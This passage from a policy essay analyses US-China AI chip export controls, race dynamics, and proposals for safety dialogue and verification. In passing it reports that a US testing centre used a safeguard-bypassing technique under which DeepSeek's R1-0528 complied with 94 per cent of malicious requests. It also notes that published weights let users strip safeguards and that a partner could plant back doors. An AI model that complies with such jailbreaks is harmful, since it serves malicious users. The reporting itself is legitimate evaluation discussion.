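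"Superintelligence Strategy" applies its comparison between AI chips and uranium to terrorists and small pariah states. For rival powers, including China, it proposes deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example by corrupting a training run or, at the extreme, attacking the data centre. The uranium argument therefore supports keeping chips from a terrorist group much better than it supports keeping them from a Chinese retailer, and it gives Beijing a reason to help keep them from terrorists.

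Uranium is also easier to police than chips. Power stations mostly use uranium containing 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bombs use about 90 per cent, so an inspector can tell them apart with the right instrument, but a chip that trains a shopping model looks the same as one that trains a hacking model. The amount of material needed for a bomb has also barely changed in decades, while the number of chips needed to reach a given level of AI falls as developers find better methods. A chip threshold that keeps a dangerous ability out of reach this year may therefore not do so in three years.

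Haydn Belfield called the American chip export rules of 2022 and 2023 "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime", a phrase that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes. But the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed to inspections and got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, while the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States offers China no comparable terms for access to the best American chips.

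*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a version closer to the treaty, in which members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" could refuse chips to any country that set itself up as an unregulated haven for AI computing. The stated reason is that such a haven would threaten the members' security and economic competitiveness, so even this design does not separate security aims from economic ones.

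Calling the controls a safety measure assumes that they are the broadest kind of security measure, one that protects people everywhere, including in China. The American rules fit that description poorly on two of the five tests. They deny chips to a rival's whole economy, and Washington has relaxed them for money. It allowed sales of the H200 in return for a 25 per cent fee, which it would not have done if it regarded the chip as comparable to uranium.

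### Whether to call controls "AI safety"

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab objected to the "AI safety" label in a post called "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". She had already criticised the wider habit of treating science as a security matter, arguing in *Bridge or Border* that forcing scientists to choose between the United States and China would leave the world less able to withstand shared threats.

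Her case against the label is known mainly from a reply, Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*. She described American AI safety researchers who told Chinese colleagues about their work on export controls and assumed the colleagues would approve, or even help. She thinks such encounters make it harder to work with China on other safety problems. The reply paraphrases her as saying that people don't take health advice from someone who has just stabbed them.

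The reply accepts that the researchers behaved foolishly and attributes their mistake to a tempting argument that ignores who keeps the chips. The argument is that everyone should support export controls because everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, the spread of powerful AI makes one more likely, and export controls slow that spread. But a Chinese scientist can agree that few people should control powerful AI and still object that all of them will be American.

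The reply still holds that controls reduce the danger, and that a country can restrict chips and still cooperate on safety. It compares this with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons while helping other countries run reactors safely. It also points out that different people usually do the two jobs. The US government and the research organisation RAND work on controls, while groups such as METR and Concordia talk to Chinese counterparts about safety.

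That division of labour works for scientists and private groups, but the governments did not divide the work in November, when Bessent did both jobs himself.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "safety". A measure can count as safety because it makes a catastrophe less likely, regardless of who supports it, or because it serves an aim that both sides can share. Controls could meet only the first definition, in which case Qian's practical advice would be right even if the reply is right about the effects. The reply makes the second definition harder to meet by extending safety to cover surveillance and human rights abuses by the Chinese state, since Beijing is unlikely to join a safety project that lists its own government among the dangers.

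The reply's author also admits to seeing no clear safety need to stop Chinese companies from developing leading models, because current models seem well short of dangerous. The author would rather ban all chip sales and let those companies rent computing power under supervision. The US government did nearly the opposite in 2026, approving H200 sales to China while restricting rentals. American officials' alarm over Anthropic's Mythos suggests that they no longer think current models are so far from dangerous, but that alarm would justify banning sales at least as well as restricting rentals.

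### Tightening first

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who criticised the H200 sales, worked on arms control with Russia before he turned to chips. Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, he advised Trump in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* not to seek a safety agreement yet. He put China about eight months behind the United States and thought its leaders believed they could catch up. He argued that as long as they believe that, they will not accept a limit that keeps them behind, and that nobody could verify their compliance if they did.

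McGuire recommends "maximum pressure". He estimates that the American lead in AI could grow to between 18 and 24 months if Washington stopped China from smuggling chips, using them remotely and buying chip-making technology, because Chinese companies will make only about 2 per cent as much computing power as American firms this year. He thinks Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries, and would keep its word because superior American models would help to catch it cheating. In the meantime, he would hold talks with Beijing only about safety.

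McGuire takes his historical evidence from the Cold War. Nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, the two governments agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. McGuire says China's leaders never went through such a scare and regard arms control as a trick that weakened the Soviet Union.

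Some of the same history fits his argument poorly. The United States had its greatest nuclear lead between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb. It proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but Moscow refused and tested its own bomb three years later. SALT I came in 1972, when the two countries' long-range forces were roughly equal. The Americans were well ahead in 1963, but the Cuban missile crisis had just badly frightened both sides.

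McGuire's plan also requires Washington to accept limits when it has the least reason to. He expects a worried Beijing to seek "modest constraints" on American AI, but does not explain why a president with a two-year lead would grant them. Bessent said in May that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were so far ahead. His remark fits McGuire's view that a lead makes talks possible, but does not show that the leading country will make concessions.

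Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a memo the AI company published during the Beijing summit, argues that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or close behind, firms in both countries will rush out models with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic wants tighter controls and action against distillation, to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It says such a lead would make safety talks with China more productive.

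Anthropic cites some evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When a US government testing centre used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested alongside it. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, which allows users to remove any safeguards.

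Anthropic competes with these companies and would gain from the policy it recommends. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that Anthropic's chief executive forecast in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, whereas the memo says 2028. The forecast may still be broadly right, but the case for a policy built around a short window weakens each time the window moves. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026), published in a Chinese newspaper, objects that the company called for tougher measures just when it could have encouraged dialogue.

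### Does a lead buy caution?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's care.

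A team gets 1 if it builds the AI safely, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity, where 0 means that a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and each knows the other's skill. The leader is ahead by a margin Δ and takes care *s*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own care to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Staying behind is at least as good when *es* is no more than Δ, so the leader can safely choose

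*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The model therefore supports Anthropic's main claim. As the margin shrinks towards zero, so does the care that the leader can take. But the margin's effect is proportional to the enmity. The numbers below are invented, with a margin of 0.1 standing for today's eight months and 0.3 for McGuire's 24.

| Race | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's care | Chance of disaster |
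|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of eight months | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Lead of 24 months | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Lead of 24 months, enmity doubled | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Two American companies | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The third row shows the weakness of maximum pressure. Tripling the lead alone halves the danger, but most of that gain disappears if the policy also doubles enmity.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser quoted in Domino Theory, raised a similar objection. He wrote that Anthropic had not explained why safety talks would survive the harsher policy it wanted. He argued that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite a new control, which is weak evidence against his view.

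Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state that bids for dominance invites sabotage. McGuire wants Beijing to see American AI as a grave threat to its security so that it will negotiate, but a frightened government might attack data centres instead.

The last row of the table applies the model to a race between American companies. A company two months ahead of an American rival is under pressure to cut corners, however far behind China is. A long American lead over China would help only if Washington used it to impose rules on all American companies. Congress might find that easier if the prospect of China winning were no longer an excuse for inaction.

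However, the excuse has been popular even while the United States was ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was a Chinese victory. The article argues that the technology industry has used the race to promote export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The industry was divided over the controls because Nvidia wanted to sell to China, but lighter regulation would use up the lead that Anthropic wants to reserve for caution.

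The model also assumes a single finish line, which McGuire, Anthropic and their critics mostly doubt exists. If AI keeps improving without a decisive winner, a company that falls behind can catch up later, which weakens the pressure to cut corners. But the leader can never be sure that it has time to stop and test.

McGuire and Anthropic both treat the controls as security measures, in Sullivan's broad sense of keeping the largest possible lead. Anthropic's picture of success for 2028 also includes American AI as the backbone of the world economy, Chinese companies shut out of most foreign markets, and leverage over Beijing on trade. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from that list that the controls are at least partly economic.

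### Chips for a safety pact

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in January 2023. He changed his mind after an eight-day book tour in China in 2026, where people kept raising AI safety unprompted. He told The Wire China that he had about 30 conversations there and did not regard them as proof. His Chinese translator had warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but speeding up.

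Mallaby wants an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The American and Chinese governments would each review powerful models before release, much as drug regulators review medicines, and would stop companies from publishing the weights of the most dangerous ones. Published weights can't be recalled, and criminals and terrorists can use them as easily as anyone else. Mallaby thinks other countries would have to follow, because none has a complete AI industry of its own.

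He would not give up the chip controls in advance. But if Beijing wanted them loosened in return for such a pact, he would consider that "sweetener" worth offering, since China was only about six months behind despite the controls.

Mallaby and McGuire disagree about which danger should come first. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Mallaby argued that Washington had to choose in 2022 between treating China as the threat and enlisting its help against terrorists and rogue states. McGuire replied that Biden's officials had considered joint management and rejected it because they believed they could secure a lasting American lead and that China would not cooperate in good faith. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is more critical, arguing that in this period a general worry about misuse of AI turned into a policy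 of slowing one country.

Mallaby's argument for trading away the controls weakens his estimate of what Washington could get for them. If the controls have done China little harm, Beijing will offer little to have them lifted. If they have done as much harm as McGuire says, Beijing would value relief highly, but Washington would be giving up far more. A deal requires Beijing to value relief more than Washington values the controls. That can happen, but it is harder if both governments make similar estimates of what chips can do.

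Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives reasons to expect China to concede little in exchange for chips. Smugglers get round the controls, developers such as DeepSeek make up for scarce chips with more efficient methods, and countries benefit from spreading AI through their economies as well as from building the best model. The article does not discuss a safety pact, and it recommends adding controls on cloud access and the use of finished models rather than dropping those on chips. But if the advantage chips give is shrinking, offering them will do less to persuade China to join a pact. China's refusal of most of the H200s it could have bought also suggests that chips are a weak incentive, though Beijing might still be interested in looser controls on chip-making machines.

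Chatham House also calls recent American policy inconsistent, with the president relaxing controls while Congress tried to tighten them. Beijing would have to consider whether the next administration would honour the bargain. Washington would worry that China could abandon its promise at any time and keep using the chips it had already received.

Smaller steps, of the kind Jervis recommended, would limit both risks. Suppose Washington agreed to release a million chips over five years, in quarterly shipments of 50,000, and needed six months to detect cheating. China could then obtain 100,000 chips after it began cheating, a tenth of the total instead of all of it. If Washington backed out, Beijing would lose the remaining shipments, but it would have kept its side of the deal only while it was receiving chips.

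### What Washington could check

How well Washington could verify such a pact depends on what China promises. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models is the easiest promise to check, because anyone can see when weights are published. American testers can also evaluate any Chinese model that is on sale or free to download, as the government testing centre did with DeepSeek's.

They can't see models that a Chinese company or army keeps to itself. An agreement about releases would therefore offer some protection against criminals and terrorists, who worry Mallaby most, but very little against China's armed forces, which worry McGuire. The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith raised a related difficulty with Mallaby. A treaty can define a nuclear weapon, and a civilian reactor looks quite different from one, but the line between acceptable and unacceptable AI is much harder to define.

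A limit on training would be harder still. Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 running at a third of its full speed would need about 9,600 years for one such run, so 9,600 of them would need a year. If China had a million such chips, one secret run would use just under 1 per cent of them. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the country's chips to rule it out.

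Selling China more chips would make this worse. If China had three million chips, the secret run would use only about a third of 1 per cent of them. American companies would at least have sales records for the chips they supplied, which Washington lacks for Huawei's, and could build in features that report a chip's location. China might refuse to buy chips with such features, since they would give a foreign government information about its data centres.

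*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies the same gap in the existing export controls. They rely on officials to check who uses a chip after its sale, catch diversion through third countries and notice buyers who combine many weaker chips, but provide no means of doing so. Researchers are working on methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites earlier work on identifying what a supercomputer is doing from the electricity it draws. Training tends to make thousands of chips work and pause together, while answering users' questions does not, so the pattern could help an inspector tell the two apart, though it would not show what the model was learning.

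Mallaby's proposal treats the controls as something a government can trade away. That need not make them an economic measure under the bargaining test, because a safety pact, unlike a soybean purchase, may itself reduce the danger. If Washington fears that terrorists will get hold of powerful AI, a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models addresses that fear directly, and allowing chip sales in return would be a fair trade. But if Washington fears the Chinese army, it would be giving up one kind of safety to gain another.

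### Keeping the two apart

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid this exchange. They want officials with technical knowledge to meet regularly and share methods for dealing with a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to do anything in return for what it learned. Export controls, any effort to make China abandon open models, and any effort to give China access to Mythos would be handled separately. Red lines and limits on releases could come later, once the two governments had some trust in each other.

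Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks because it feared them itself, whatever the other did. He rejects trading safety for chips, since officials who adopt safety measures only to obtain a concession will carry them out half-heartedly. If China wants only looser controls, he says, the United States should walk away. He does not expect trust, but he thinks dialogue often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on it, though not whether it will act.

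In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, the Chinese scholar Xiao (2026) also presents safety as one of the few areas still open to cooperation, but blames Washington for treating AI as a contest.

McGuire agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that export controls should stay off the agenda, but disagrees with them about the purpose of the talks. He sees the talks as preparation for an agreement that Beijing will one day have to accept because of an American lead. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using safety discussions to hold back Chinese models, because they think export controls should do that.

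The main attraction of keeping chip controls and safety agreements separate is that doing so does not depend on whether the controls are security or economic measures. But each government has to keep its grievances out of the safety talks, and either one can raise them again, as the Chinese delegation did in Geneva.

### When safety research makes models stronger

A more serious difficulty is that some safety work also improves the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. People compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and they adjust the first model to score higher on the second model's predictions. This teaches the first model to refuse harmful requests, but also to follow instructions, which makes it more useful to a business or an army.

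Sheehan would weigh a technique's safety benefit against the capability it adds. He would be glad for an adversary to adopt one that made its models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. McGuire's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the eight-month American lead that would erase. He says that AI's hacking abilities double every four months. At that rate, a 2 per cent improvement in Chinese models equals about three and a half days of progress, and a 25 per cent improvement equals nearly six weeks. These estimates assume that American developers already use the technique and that capability is a single number, which it isn't, but they show why the size of the capability gain matters more than whether there is one.

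Whether three and a half days is acceptable depends on the purpose of the controls. If Washington wants to keep a particular military ability from China, it can easily accept losing them. If it wants the largest possible lead, every lost day matters, and an official could object to almost any useful exchange. Keeping the controls separate from safety agreements therefore works much better under Yellen's account of the controls than under Sullivan's.

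During the Cold War, the United States shared a nuclear safety device with its main enemy. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. The locks did not make the bombs more powerful, and early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. But they still had some military value, because an army can station a locked weapon in places where it would not risk an unlocked one.

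### Topics that rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) tries to sort safety research by the risk of sharing it. The paper reviews why rivals have cooperated on sensitive technology in the past and how American and Chinese researchers work together now, then assesses four areas of safety research against four dangers.

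| Danger of cooperating | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| AI becomes more capable everywhere | Safety methods also improve performance or make a risky model fit to release |
| The rival gains more | The follower learns more from joint work than the leader does |
| Secrets leak | Tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons reveal what weapons experts know |
| One side does deliberate harm | A partner hides a back door in jointly built software |

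Ben Bucknall and his colleagues found two areas that may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals: methods for verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols for developing and testing it. Both pose relatively little of the risk listed in the table. For example, a method for proving how many chips were used in a training run does not make the resulting model more capable, and neither government would trust the method unless both could examine it. Bucknall and his colleagues assessed only the risks of cooperation and left the benefits of each area to later work.

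They also distinguish coordination, in which governments pursue the same aim separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The dialogue MacCarthy and Schonander propose would be mostly coordination, which exposes fewer secrets. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate, writing more AI papers together than those of any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American research on AI safety, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

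*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 US and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages, noting which risks each mentions and what remedies it proposes. It finds moderate or strong overlap on several subjects, including the reliability of AI systems, the transparency of algorithms and the need to consult many groups.

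Shared vocabulary is a useful start for diplomats, but it can hide different concerns. According to Lawfare, companies that register a generative AI service in China must pass tests covering 31 safety risks. Sheehan notes that the early Chinese rules were mainly about keeping control of information online. An American and a Chinese official could both say they want safe and reliable models while one is thinking of bioweapons and the other of forbidden political opinions.

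Documents also show what governments are willing to say, which is often what commits them to least. Verification has little rhetorical appeal, but a limit on training or a trade of chips for safety could hardly work without it. Engineers could develop verification methods while every export control stayed in force, as American and Soviet scientists did at the nuclear test sites in 1988. Verification was not on the agenda that Bessent described in November.
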